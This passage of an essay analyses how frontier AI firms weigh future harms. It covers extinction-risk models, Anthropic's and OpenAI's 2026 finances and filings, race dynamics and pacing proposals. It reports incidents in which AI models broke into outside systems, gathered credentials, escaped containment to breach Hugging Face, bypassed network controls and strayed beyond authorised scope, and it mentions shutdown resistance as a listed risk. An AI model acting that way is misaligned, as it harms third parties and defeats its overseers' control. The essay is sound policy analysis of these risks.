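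The strict form of this view also has trouble with ordinary pollution. As Mogensen noted, large decisions change who is born. If a company chooses a cheaper lining for its waste pit, the people poisoned by the leak in 2150 will probably not be the same people who would have lived there otherwise. If their lives are still worth living, the company seems to have made nobody worse off. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem, and few of them accept that the company did nothing wrong.

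One can avoid this problem by dropping the assumption that the victims must be the same people in both cases. Whoever lives beside the pit in 2150 has a claim not to be poisoned. This doesn't imply that anyone must live there in 2150, so a person can condemn the leak without believing that extinction deprives the unborn of anything. This position is coherent and probably close to what many people think. However, it cannot explain why it would be a pity if everybody now alive chose to have no children and humanity came to a painless end. Those who think it would be a pity can point to losses that do not depend on the unborn, such as the end of every language and every unfinished piece of research.

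None of this rescues the company's calculation. It was 82,000 times too low before anyone mentioned future people.

A person-affecting view can, however, recommend taking great risks. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, counts only people now alive and compares their life expectancy with and without superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human. Without it, he assumes that they have 40 years left on average. With it, medicine might hold everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07%, which gives a life expectancy of some 1,400 years. If launching superintelligence carries a probability x of killing everyone, it lengthens the average life when

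(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below 97%.

The limit is that high mainly because of two assumptions. The first is that superintelligence would raise life expectancy to 1,400 years. If it raised life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, the limit would be 33%. The second is that people value a year of life in the 31st century as much as next year. If they count each year for 3% less than the one before, 1,400 years are worth about 33 undiscounted years and 40 years are worth about 18, so the limit falls to about 44%. Discounting makes people more cautious here because the danger comes much sooner than most of the benefit.

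Life expectancy is also a poor guide to what people would choose. At a 96% risk, average life expectancy goes up, but in 24 cases out of 25 everybody dies at once. The model also offers only a choice between now and never. When Bostrom lets safety research reduce the risk over time, the best delay is usually no more than a few years, though a 3% discount rate makes it longer. In a preface to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he warns that he has set aside the interests of possible future generations and that a full judgment would need other factors too. His 2003 argument included those generations and would justify waiting millions of years.

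### How much risk to accept

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones tries to weigh AI's benefits against its extinction risk in money. He supposes that AI raises everyone's consumption by 10% for each year that it runs and brings a 1% chance of extinction each year. He values a year of life in the United States at about six times a year's consumption. The expected loss of life from running the AI for another year is then worth 1% of six years' consumption, or 6% of one year's. This is less than the 10% gain, so running it is worthwhile. If the yearly risk is 2%, the loss is 12% and nobody should ever switch the AI on.

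As people get richer, the value of life rises relative to consumption, and they should stop running the AI when the value of life reaches ten times consumption. When that happens depends on η, the Ramsey rule's measure of how quickly extra money loses its value. If η is 1, they should run the AI for 40 years, which would make them 55 times as rich but carry a one-in-three chance of extinction. If η is 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when they would be 57% richer and have taken a 4% chance of extinction.

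Future people make no difference to this result. A larger or longer-lasting population would lose more from extinction but also gain more from growth, and the two effects cancel exactly.

In Jones's second model, the risk from AI comes all at once, and he calculates the largest risk society should accept. With η at 2 and growth rising from 2% to 10%, the limit is 4.9%. Infinite consumption raises it only to 7.1%, because extra money does little for people who are already rich. The limit rises much further if AI also halves the death rate, because longer lives directly compensate for the risk of dying. The table shows the results when the future gets almost its full weight.

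| With infinite consumption and η at 2 | Ordinary discounting | Much less discounting |
|---|---|---|
| AI does not lengthen lives | 7.1% | 3.1% |
| AI halves the death rate | 30% | 91% |

More weight on future people makes society more careful in the first row but almost reckless in the second. Jones assumes that births continue at the same rate, so longer lives mean more people alive at any time, for ever, and a planner who cares about the distant future will risk nearly everything for that. The second result depends heavily on this assumption. If the planet could hold only a fixed number of people, longer lives would mean fewer births, and the total number of years lived would stay the same.

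Neither model includes Parfit's comparison. Jones treats a 10% chance of extinction as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population, because each person's chance of dying is the same in both cases. He adds that many people feel the two are different, and that accounting for the difference would lower the acceptable risk.

### How much to spend on reducing it

In a 2025 paper, Jones assumes that AI will be developed and asks how much society should spend to make it safer. He begins with Covid-19, which threatened to kill about 0.3% of the population. Americans gave up nearly 4% of a year's output to fight it. At $10 million a life, an American should be willing to pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% risk of death, which is more than the country's yearly output per person.

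How much it makes sense to spend depends on how far spending reduces the risk. In Jones's main case, AI brings a 1% risk of extinction after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a whole year's output would remove a quarter of it. Jones finds that society should spend 15.8% of its output every year for the ten years, counting only people now alive. If it also counts as many future people as there are present ones, and values each of their lives at twice the remaining life of an adult today, the figure is 29.5%. Across ten million simulations with different assumptions, the average was 8.1%, although in a third of them the best policy was to spend nothing, because the risk was small or spending did little to reduce it.

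Jones's main result, 15.8% of income, seems too high on his own assumptions. Spending that share for ten years would cost each person about $88,000 at the $56,000 a year he uses. It would reduce the risk from 1% to 0.67%, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million a life. The March 2025 version of the model appears to count the benefit of ten years of spending but the cost of only one, because it measures income in ten-year periods and the value of life in single years.

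With both in the same units, the main case justifies no spending if only living people count, and about 5% of output a year if future people count as Jones proposes. Counting future people therefore determines whether any spending is worthwhile, whereas in Jones's version it only doubled the amount. If only living people counted, some spending would be justified once the risk passed about 2.4%, and about 8% of output a year would be justified at a risk of 5%, the lower of the two survey medians.

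The model also assumes that the people who pay are the only ones who would die. On Jones's assumptions, the first dollar Americans spent on protection would save about 40 cents' worth of American lives, but nearly $10 worth of lives worldwide if every life were valued the same as an American one.

The same dollar would reduce a $1 trillion company's expected loss by about one hundredth of a cent. Jones's figure for how much spending reduces the risk is a guess, and the cheapest precautions may be thousands of times more effective, so a company would pay for those. He calls AI developers' externalities huge and asks whether governments should tax AI chips and spend the revenue on safety research.

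## How far ahead frontier AI firms plan

Frontier AI firms, which build the most capable general AI models, do not look like the short-sighted companies that critics usually complain about. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has signed contracts that run to 2036 and a twenty-year lease on a data campus in Kentucky. Yet it releases a new model every month or two, and its managers expect some of the dangers they warn about within a year. How long a firm will wait for profit, how often it releases products and how far ahead it looks for harm are separate matters.

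### Waiting for profit

The fullest account of one such firm's plans is Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing US regulators require before a company sells shares to the public. Anthropic filed it on October 26. Moran's *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (2026) reports that the company sold 980 million shares at $83 each, raising $81.3 billion, and was valued at around $2 trillion on its first day of trading. OpenAI filed its own papers confidentially in June 2026 and hopes to list in 2027, but had not set a date by early December, according to NTV's *Gelir hedefi tutmadı. Çalışanlara yeni talimat* (2026).

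Anthropic has lost money every year since its founding in 2021. In the first half of 2026 it reported a net loss of $80.7 billion on revenue of $16.3 billion, but $72.4 billion of that loss was not cash. Anthropic had raised money through notes that convert into shares, and accounting rules made it record a loss as its shares became more valuable (The Indian Express, 2026). Its operating loss, the shortfall from running the business, was only $693 million. It made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third.

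These losses make Anthropic's investors look more patient than they have had to be. By mid-2026 they had put in $141.1 billion, and the company still held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments, as the commentator thezvi notes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. It had used less than $10 billion of their money in five years.

The people who bought shares in November have to be more patient. At the offer price, Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion, counting shares that employees may still receive. If it pays no dividends for ten years and investors require a return of 10% a year, it must be worth about $3.9 trillion by 2036. If investors then value it at 25 times its yearly profit, it will need to earn about $156 billion a year. Its revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion.

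OpenAI is further from making money. It expects to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026 and, according to NTV, another $40 billion in 2027. It had more than $130 billion on its balance sheet at the end of September, enough for about three years at that pace. It has told investors that its revenue could grow from about $35 billion this year to about $105 billion next year.

So investors in this industry will certainly pay for distant profits, which counts against premise 1. But they may still use a high discount rate. Anthropic's nine-month revenue was 13 times its level a year earlier, and an investor who expects even a fraction of that growth to continue can discount at 30% and still find the shares cheap.

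### What the computing contracts add up to

Computing power is Anthropic's largest expense, costing $8.95 billion, or 55% of revenue, in the first half of 2026. Anthropic has promised to buy far more, but news reports on its filing give different totals. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) puts the promised purchases at $417 billion, while a New York Times tally cited by The Indian Express came to as much as $807 billion.

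The lower figure covers only future leases of computing capacity and infrastructure. A Wall Street Journal report carried by the Indian business paper Mint instead counted agreements to buy computing capacity, worth more than $475 billion over seven to ten years, or more than $750 billion with chip leases added. The $417 billion and the $475 billion add up to about $890 billion, more than any total published that week, so some contracts are probably included in both.

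The $807 billion is a maximum, because the cost of some deals depends on conditions such as how much capacity the suppliers deliver. The total rose again a week later, when Anthropic put its purchases and leases at about $895.4 billion in an amended filing of November 2, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

The terms of the contracts matter as much as the totals. The table shows the four largest suppliers that Anthropic named.

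| Supplier | Amount | Can Anthropic get out of it? |
|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $114.5bn | Largely not, even if it doesn't use the capacity |
| Amazon | At least $110bn, up to April 2036 | Largely not |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9bn | Largely not |
| SpaceXAI, a subsidiary of SpaceX | Up to $120.5bn, into 2029 | Yes, on 90 days' notice from early 2027 |

Anthropic therefore owes the first three at least $269 billion almost whatever happens. The SpaceXAI contract is much less binding than its size suggests, because Anthropic can leave at 90 days' notice. Once all the capacity is running, the contract will cost about $3.1 billion a month (Hindustan Times, 2026), so leaving would mean about $9 billion in further payments.

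It is similarly unclear whether OpenAI is bound to its planned spending. Mint describes about $750 billion through 2030 as projected spending on computing, while Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026) describes about $750 billion as commitments the company has signed up for. OpenAI can revise a projection on its own but would have to renegotiate a commitment. Spread evenly over five years, the sum is $150 billion a year, three times OpenAI's current annual rate of revenue.

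### How ten-year contracts can shorten a horizon

A company that has promised to pay suppliers until 2036 has good reason to want to be in business then. But the payments begin now, and the revenue that must cover them could shrink within months. About 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from customers who pay by usage, and they can cut their spending by using Claude less.

Anthropic has to pay $69.8 billion of its commitments within twelve months. At the third quarter's rate, its revenue over a year would be $67.8 billion, which wouldn't cover those payments, let alone its other expenses. But its revenue is still growing quickly, and the cash it held in September, the proceeds of the offering and a $26 billion private sale of shares add up to about $237 billion, more than three times the amount due. The pressure comes later, because if Anthropic spread the remaining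 $826 billion evenly over the following nine years, it would have to pay about $92 billion a year.

Fixed computing contracts also make it more expensive to delay a release. Suppose Anthropic holds back a finished model for three months of extra tests, and its revenue in those months is 20% lower as a result. At the third quarter's rate, it loses $3.4 billion in sales. If it pays only for the computing it uses, and that bill falls in line with sales, it saves about $1.9 billion, so the delay costs $1.5 billion. If it has to pay for the capacity anyway, the delay costs the full $3.4 billion, more than twice as much, even though the company's discount rate is the same. In that case, Anthropic could at least use the idle machines for the tests.

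Enforcement involves a similar trade-off. Anthropic estimates that 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion, came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage policies or commercial terms. Some of these customers may have done nothing dangerous, but Anthropic keeps earning money from them while it investigates, so faster investigations would reduce its revenue in the quarter when it most needs to pay suppliers. It expects this share of revenue to fall as enforcement improves.

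On December 3, 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told staff in a memo that "time-discounted revenue" would replace weekly users as the company's guiding measure (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI makes revenue its 'north star' ahead of its planned IPO*). He asked them to plan around six months instead of two years, because "two years is an eternity in AI". He linked the change to the planned IPO, which would bring more scrutiny of the company's business figures. On the same day, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's revenue had stalled at about $50 billion a year, nearly 20% below its internal target.

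Time-discounted revenue resembles present value but leaves out costs. Discounting at ordinary rates, however, would not produce a six-month horizon. At the average corporate hurdle rate of 15.7%, revenue in two years is worth about 80% as much as the same revenue in six months. For the extra eighteen months to halve its value, OpenAI would have to discount at about 59% a year. At that rate, a $10 billion clean-up bill due in thirty years has a present value of less than $10,000.

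Nobody at OpenAI has proposed valuing harms that way. The six-month rule probably reflects a short planning horizon more than a high discount rate, because a product designed for 2028 may be obsolete before it goes on sale. Brockman also made exceptions for long-term bets such as drug development, and said OpenAI would keep investing in its most advanced reasoning models.

Work that never brings in revenue is a bigger problem for this measure. A study of whether a model might deceive its makers may be worth a great deal to people in 2060, but if it earns nothing, its time-discounted revenue is zero at any discount rate. Brockman did say that OpenAI would "thread safety and security through everything we do", according to Mint's *ChatGPT's free tier to stay, but OpenAI to push subscriptions, ads* (2026). He also told staff to resist commercial pressures that get in the way of the company's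 mission, which would mean making exceptions to the measure they are supposed to follow.

Anthropic's staff now also have a share price to watch. Its founders must wait up to a year before selling, but other employees could sell up to a tenth of their holdings from the first day of trading. In Stein's model, managers who plan to sell even a few percent of their shares have a strong reason to inflate current earnings. The founders' restriction matters more because most employees don't decide when to release a model, but a year is short compared with the timescale of almost any harm discussed so far.

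### Release dates and time for tests

Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 5 in June 2026 and Claude Opus 5 in July. Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded Opus 5 on September 22, about two months later (Reuters, 2026, *Anthropic unveils Claude Opus 5.5*). OpenAI launched GPT-6 in September and GPT-6.2 by the end of November. At both companies, a newer model now overtakes the leading one after two or three months.

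A company can release models often without rushing its tests, because it can test several models at once. Outsiders know little about how long the tests take. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers only days to evaluate new models, although testers had had six months with GPT-4 (released in 2023). One of the GPT-4 testers said that some dangerous abilities were found only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the process more efficient. That may well be true, and the report is now old by the industry's standards. But if some faults still take two months to find, a company on this schedule will discover them at about the time it releases its next model.

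In its IPO filing, Anthropic lists the risk that its models may develop too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. It also uses its current models to help build new ones, which could pass on flaws that are hard to detect. thezvi interprets the filing to mean that using AI to speed up AI research is the core of Anthropic's business plan, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals without it. If he is right, Anthropic's plan for growth will also make it harder to find time for testing.

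Firms do some checking after customers have the model. In June 2026 Anthropic suspended access to two of its most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks. It restored access in early July after reworking the safeguards.

### Whose harm, and when

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people affected by the company's conduct and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". That phrase comes closest to a duty towards later generations, but it does not specify how much weight they should get. A director could cite it to delay a model that might do permanent damage, or to release one quickly because it might help cure diseases. Anthropic also tells investors that it cannot promise to achieve the purpose, according to the Los Angeles Times'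 *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026).

Most of what Anthropic tells investors about harm is in the filing's section on risk factors, which takes up 93 of 335 pages, compared with 38 pages in SpaceX's filing. The dangers listed include new biological weapons, cyberattacks, models that resist being shut down and "existential risks to humanity". A risk factor is something that could reduce the value of an investor's shares, so Anthropic has to explain how each danger might do that. Mint's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* quotes Anthropic's warning that if models develop too fast for adequate safeguards, there may be safety incidents, new regulation or damage to the company's reputation, which "could adversely affect our business".

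Under premise 3, harms affect a firm's decisions in this way, as costs the firm expects to bear. But the law requires Anthropic to write about harm like this, so the wording is weak evidence of how its managers think. Readers have also disagreed about the tone. The Los Angeles Times found the effort to warn investors remarkable, while thezvi complained that Anthropic mentioned existential risk only briefly and was playing down the danger. The prospectus looks alarming next to an ordinary company's, but restrained next to the public statements of Anthropic's own managers.

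Anthropic also warns that it may be unable to insure against a catastrophic incident because the damages could be so large, and it has tried to limit its liability in its terms of service. Without insurance it pays no premium, and no expense in its accounts rises with the danger. The prices investors pay for its securities don't reflect the danger either. thezvi, comparing Anthropic's bonds with its shares, remarks that the two would perform identically if AI killed everyone.

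Anthropic's managers talk about near-term dangers. In September 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that within six to twelve months AI might be able to lead a swarm of agents that could take over the internet. In an essay that month he argued that slowing the whole industry by "even an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk. For dangers this close, the discount rate matters much less than the limit on what the company can lose.

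The firms' safety frameworks are better evidence than the prospectus of how managers define harm, because managers don't write them mainly for investors. In these documents a company lists the dangerous abilities it tests for and states what it will do if it finds them. In the version of its Preparedness Framework that it published in April 2025, OpenAI defined severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. It also set five conditions for tracking a danger. The risk should be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. (OpenAI said in August 2026 that it would rewrite its safety rules.)

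These definitions contain no discount rate, so a death in thirty years would count as much as one today. But they put extinction in the same category as an accident that kills 5,000 people. The condition about remedies partly accounts for permanent loss, which Parfit thought made extinction much worse than other disasters. It would also exclude dangers that build up slowly and could still be reversed, and many of the harms that present decisions leave to later generations are of this kind.

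Google's framework also relies on thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could do severe harm without further safeguards. Because such thresholds concern what a model can do when the company tests it, a company that follows them looks ahead about as far as its next model or two. Neither OpenAI's five conditions nor Google's thresholds give separate weight to people not yet born.

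In its original 2023 framework, Anthropic pledged not to train more capable models unless adequate safeguards were already in place. According to the newsletter Memorandum, the company replaced this pledge in February 2026 with a policy of pausing only if it led the field and there was a material risk of catastrophe.

Anthropic has committed $200 million to work with governments on how AI will change economies and jobs, and its researchers build models to forecast the disruption. The company will probably never have to pay for the harm this disruption causes, so the spending is evidence against premise 3, though the sum is only about 0.3% of annual revenue at the third quarter's rate.

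### What made the firms stop in 2026

Several decisions in 2026 cost the firms time and money. In most cases, something had already gone wrong.

Four Anthropic models broke into other organisations' computer systems during security exercises because someone had misconfigured the test environment and left it connected to the internet. One model gained administrator access, collected passwords and other credentials, and read an individual's personal information. Anthropic then suspended some cybersecurity tests and riskier training exercises. It found no evidence that the models had deliberately evaded oversight.

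In July, OpenAI's models escaped containment and breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI also held back its largest planned training run until August 28 (*Path to Astra*, 2026). On September 20, an agent in training got past network controls and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run. It also paused all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved tools, according to the Press Trust of India in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

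Reuters (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI dropped a public release of GPT-6.1 Astra planned for October because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. OpenAI made this decision without waiting for someone outside the company to be harmed. Anthropic also acted in advance, delaying the initial training of a new model by more than a month to improve its protection against theft. Both decisions dealt with harms that could have come within weeks or months.

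Pauses of this length are cheap enough that a company could choose them out of self-interest. If a two-week pause delayed all of OpenAI's $1.25 trillion value by two weeks, it would cost the owners $3.9 billion at a discount rate of 8.4%, or about $7 billion at 15.7%. The true cost was surely lower, since the company carried on with much of its business. Even at these costs, the pause would be worthwhile for the owners if it cut the chance of the company's ruin by 0.3 to 0.6 percentage points. A reduction of that size seems plausible after a break-in at another company, with regulators taking an interest.

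So the pauses do not show that anyone gave weight to later generations, though they may still have protected them. An agent that ignores the limits of its task can do modest damage today, and a more capable agent with the same fault might do irreversible damage. Engineers who fix the fault to avoid an embarrassing incident next month also reduce that later danger.

The slowdown that Amodei described would be at least 26 times as long as OpenAI's two-week pause. If everyone waited and Anthropic's $2 trillion value simply arrived later, a one-year delay would cost its owners about $155 billion at a discount rate of 8.4%, and a two-year delay about $300 billion. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports that, on the day the shares began trading, Amodei promised to pace training and release, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident that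 the systems are safe, and said the company would not bend to business or political pressure. thezvi interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic will not slow down alone.

Nothing the firms did in 2026 tested a promise of that size. OpenAI had GPT-6.2 on sale by the end of November, so shelving GPT-6.1 seems to have delayed it by only weeks. People familiar with the company blamed its stalled revenue largely on the new model's lacklustre debut. A better test would be a firm giving up a large amount of revenue because of a distant danger, without an incident or investigation to prompt it. Anthropic's month of work to prevent theft comes closest, although that work also protected the company's most valuable product.

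## Whether a firm in a race can slow down for the sake of the future

If Anthropic and all its rivals waited a year, it would cost Anthropic's owners about $155 billion. Waiting alone could cost them several times as much, because a competitor might take Anthropic's customers before it started again. So even a firm with patient shareholders and managers who care about people in 2100 may find it too expensive to slow down.

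### How rivalry raises the discount rate

Suppose a firm's cost of capital is 10%, and in each year that it holds back it has a 30% chance of losing its place in the industry for good. A dollar of profit due next year is worth 91 cents today if the firm is sure to earn it. With only a 70% chance of earning it, the dollar is worth 0.7 ÷ 1.1, or about 64 cents. Each later year then counts for 64% of the one before, as it would at a firm with no rivals and a discount rate of 57%. In general

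race-adjusted discount rate = (1 + r) ÷ (1 − h) − 1

where r is the cost of capital and h is the yearly chance of losing its place while it holds back. The table applies this to a firm worth $2 trillion whose whole value depends on what it is delaying.

| Length of delay | Cost if all rivals wait too (10%) | Cost if the firm waits alone (57%) |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 0.4%, or $7bn | 1.7%, or $34bn |
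| 90 days | 2.3%, or $46bn | 10.5%, or $211bn |
| 1 year | 9%, or $182bn | 36%, or $727bn |

The percentages also show how much risk the firm would accept if it considered only its own value. Suppose that launching now might ruin the company and that waiting a year would remove that risk. The firm would wait at any risk above 9% if its rivals waited too, but only at risks above 36% if they did not.

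Nobody in this example is impatient, and the race-adjusted rate would be 43% even if the cost of capital were zero. Longer-dated pay and more patient shareholders would therefore remove only a small part of the pressure, while an agreement among rivals would remove most of it.

The 30% figure is invented and is probably too high for short delays. The lead in this industry changes every few months, and firms that lose it stay competitive. thezvi describes the third quarter of 2026 as a rough patch for Anthropic, whose models had slipped against OpenAI's, yet its revenue grew 45% in those three months. But AI now helps to build the next generation of AI, and a firm that gets this working first might pull further ahead each month. In that case, 30% could be too low.

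### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, ask how careful rival teams will be when each wants to build the first very powerful AI. In their model, each of n teams has an ability drawn at random between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest ability minus safety wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

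A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for "enmity". A firm that cares only about its share price has an e close to 1, since its shares may be worthless whether a rival wins or everybody dies. Someone who mainly wants humanity to survive has an e close to 0.

If no team knows anyone's ability, even its own, each has a 1/n chance of winning. Suppose one of them cuts its safety by a tiny amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε ÷ µ, and beating a rival is worth s × e. But whenever it would have won anyway, it has added ε to the chance of disaster, which costs ε ÷ n. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost, at

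s = µ ÷ (e × n)

or at full safety if that comes to more than 1.

If every team knows everyone's ability, the ablest team wins, and its safety level, s, depends on its lead, Δ. To overtake it, the second team would have to lower its own safety to s − Δ. It would rather let the leader win if s − Δ is less than s × (1 − e), the value it puts on the leader's success, where e is how much less it values a rival's win than its own. The leader can therefore keep its safety as high as Δ ÷ e and still win. With a lead of 0.1 and an e of 1, it takes a tenth of the possible precautions.

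The table gives the chance of disaster when e is 0.5. When µ is 1, a team can gain as much by dropping all its precautions as by going from the least to the greatest ability. When µ is 5, that increase in ability gains the team five times as much as dropping all its precautions.

| What the teams know | µ = 1, two teams | µ = 1, five teams | µ = 5, two teams | µ = 5, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
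| Nothing | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Their own ability | 56% | 72% | 3% | 1% |
| Everyone's ability | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

Adding teams to a race usually makes it more dangerous. The exception is when ability matters a lot and each team knows only its own. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

More surprisingly, the race becomes more dangerous when teams know how capable they and their rivals are. A team without this knowledge takes moderate care, while a leader who can see a rival close behind has a reason to take less. But Armstrong and colleagues add that secrecy makes trust and agreements harder.

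Giving weight to the future greatly reduces the chance of disaster in this model, but it doesn't make the race safe. With µ at 1 and five teams that know each other's abilities, the chance of disaster is 83% if e is 1. If e is 0.1, meaning each team values a rival's success at nine-tenths of its own, the chance is still 22%, because the leader is sometimes only just ahead.

The model has one finishing line and one winner, and each team chooses its level of safety once. Real firms sell competing products side by side and can change course after a small accident, as OpenAI did after its models broke into Hugging Face. The model also has no regulator and no customers who will pay more for a safer product. It is more useful for showing the direction of each factor's effect than for the percentages.

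### "If we stop, someone less careful will lead"

People who work at AI firms often defend continuing on the ground that stopping would make things worse. The argument needs four premises.

1. Other developers will build very powerful AI soon, whether or not this firm does.
2. The firm's work does not make them build it much sooner.
3. The firm is more careful than they are.
4. If the firm pauses, it loses its influence over how they build it.

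If all four are true, a firm that cares about later generations should keep going.

People usually support the first premise by pointing to China. Amodei argued in January 2026 that democracies must move fast enough to outpace autocracies, according to Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI’s fast coming changes*. But how soon the others get there matters as much as whether they do. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, thinks that Anthropic and OpenAI dominate the frontier and that the rest will struggle to catch up. If so, when one of the two stops, the other gets a longer lead, which it could use to take precautions. In the race model, going from five teams to four lowers the chance of disaster from 67% to 61% when µ is 1, e is 0.5 and everyone's ability is known. The teams in the model are equally careful, so the argument for staying in the race has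 to rest on the firm being more careful than the others.

Amodei (2026) concedes part of the second premise in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He describes a "Race to the Top", in which a careful company shows that responsible practices are possible and its competitors copy them. He says this works better for the company in front, but that being in front "also accelerates the field". He thinks Anthropic's record shows that the trade-off has been worth it. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic draws others into a race to superintelligence as well as a race to good practice, and that this is a bad trade-off if the best practice in the industry is still inadequate.

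Some invented numbers show how a careful firm could either lower or raise the overall risk by joining the race. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 6% if the careful firm leads and 10% if another firm does, and the careful firm has a 40% chance of leading. Its presence then lowers the overall risk from 10% to 8.4%. But suppose it also brings powerful AI forward by a year, and an extra year of preparation would have cut the other firms' risk to 8%. The world would then have been slightly safer without the careful firm.

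Any firm can assert the third premise, but they cannot all be the most careful. In 2026, models from both Anthropic and OpenAI broke into other organisations' systems. The premise also has to be true of the firm when it leads, after years of competition, rather than when it was founded. In the race model, a leader with a narrow lead takes few precautions unless its e is very low.

On the fourth premise, Amodei concedes in a footnote that a company can still pull others upward when it isn't leading, though with less force. One of his mechanisms is recruitment. When candidates accept a job at Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which then take more interest in it. A company that had just delayed a model for safety reasons should find this easier, not harder. (thezvi worries that some candidates name a practice mainly to fit in,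 so that other companies overrate its pull.)

The longer a firm pauses, the more influence it is likely to lose. Bostrom describes a "frontrunner unilaterally burning lead", a firm that spends its advantage on extra precautions and resumes when a competitor catches up. He finds this relatively attractive because it needs no enforcement and cannot easily become permanent. He also thinks that nobody leads by more than a few months. A firm that pauses for two months can expect to keep its customers, staff and political voice, while one that pauses alone for three years may lose most of them. The risk of losing influence is therefore a weak argument against short pauses and a fairly strong one against long pauses, but it gives a firm no reason to refuse a pause that also binds its rivals.

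### What firms have promised to do

In February 2026, Anthropic decided that it would pause only if it led the field and there was a material risk of catastrophe. If every firm adopted that rule, only the leader would ever pause, and only until another firm caught up. The second-placed firm would have no duty to stop, however dangerous its model was.

In September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, asked the whole industry to slow down. (An open letter to which the essay links is also called "Pacing the Frontier".) He had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because researchers could have learned little from the weak models of the time. Two things had changed his mind: AI was speeding up its own development, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He proposed three steps:

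- Each company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress.
- Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed itself only to the first. The second is legally difficult without government help, presumably because competition law treats an agreement among rivals to slow down as a cartel.

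Altman promised that OpenAI would also admit evaluators. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Elon Musk endorsed the proposal but thought that research itself was unlikely to slow, though companies could keep new abilities from the public. Withholding new abilities would not address Amodei's first worry, since a company can use an unreleased model to build the next one.

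Governments were less keen. Alberto reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and that China's *Global Times* called the plan an attempt to curb Chinese AI. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives drive a race to the bottom, so he objects to letting the industry police itself. He notes that Amodei's company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares.

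Admitting evaluators is the easiest first step because it does not slow a company down. But thezvi says that neither company has delivered the full access it promised, because both have trade secrets to protect. He interprets Anthropic's October filing to mean that the company will admit evaluators on its own, but that any other step must apply across the industry.

On November 30 Anthropic went somewhat further. Amodei announced that it had delayed the first stage of training its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if its safety work had not progressed enough by January, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Dozens of engineers had moved from improving the models' abilities to safety and security, and more than 100 other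 employees were to follow. Smaller-scale research continued, which will make up for some of the lost time.

This is evidence that a firm in a race can slow down a little. At the 57% discount rate, delaying Anthropic's whole value by six weeks would have cost about $100 billion, or 5% of that value. The actual cost was probably much lower, because the delay affected only one future model and Anthropic kept selling its existing ones.

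The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* (2026) reports that Amodei also promised Anthropic would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build later ones. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that he recommends a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days when the new model is much more capable. A firm that fears its rivals would be expected to choose a shorter wait for itself than it recommends for everyone. With the invented 30% chance, waiting 60 to 90 days alongside everyone else harms a firm as much as waiting 13 to 19 days alone. The close match with Amodei's 14 days is a coincidence, but the calculation shows how a firm could sincerely want the longer wait and adopt only the shorter one. Amodei himself concludes that only legislation will make every company comply.

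He still opposes stopping altogether because he thinks authoritarian states must not build the technology first, its benefits are great, and it can be built safely. Only the first reason concerns a race. thezvi therefore wants him to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause that bound everybody, and suspects he would not. If that is right, rivalry explains how long Anthropic delays but not why it keeps building.

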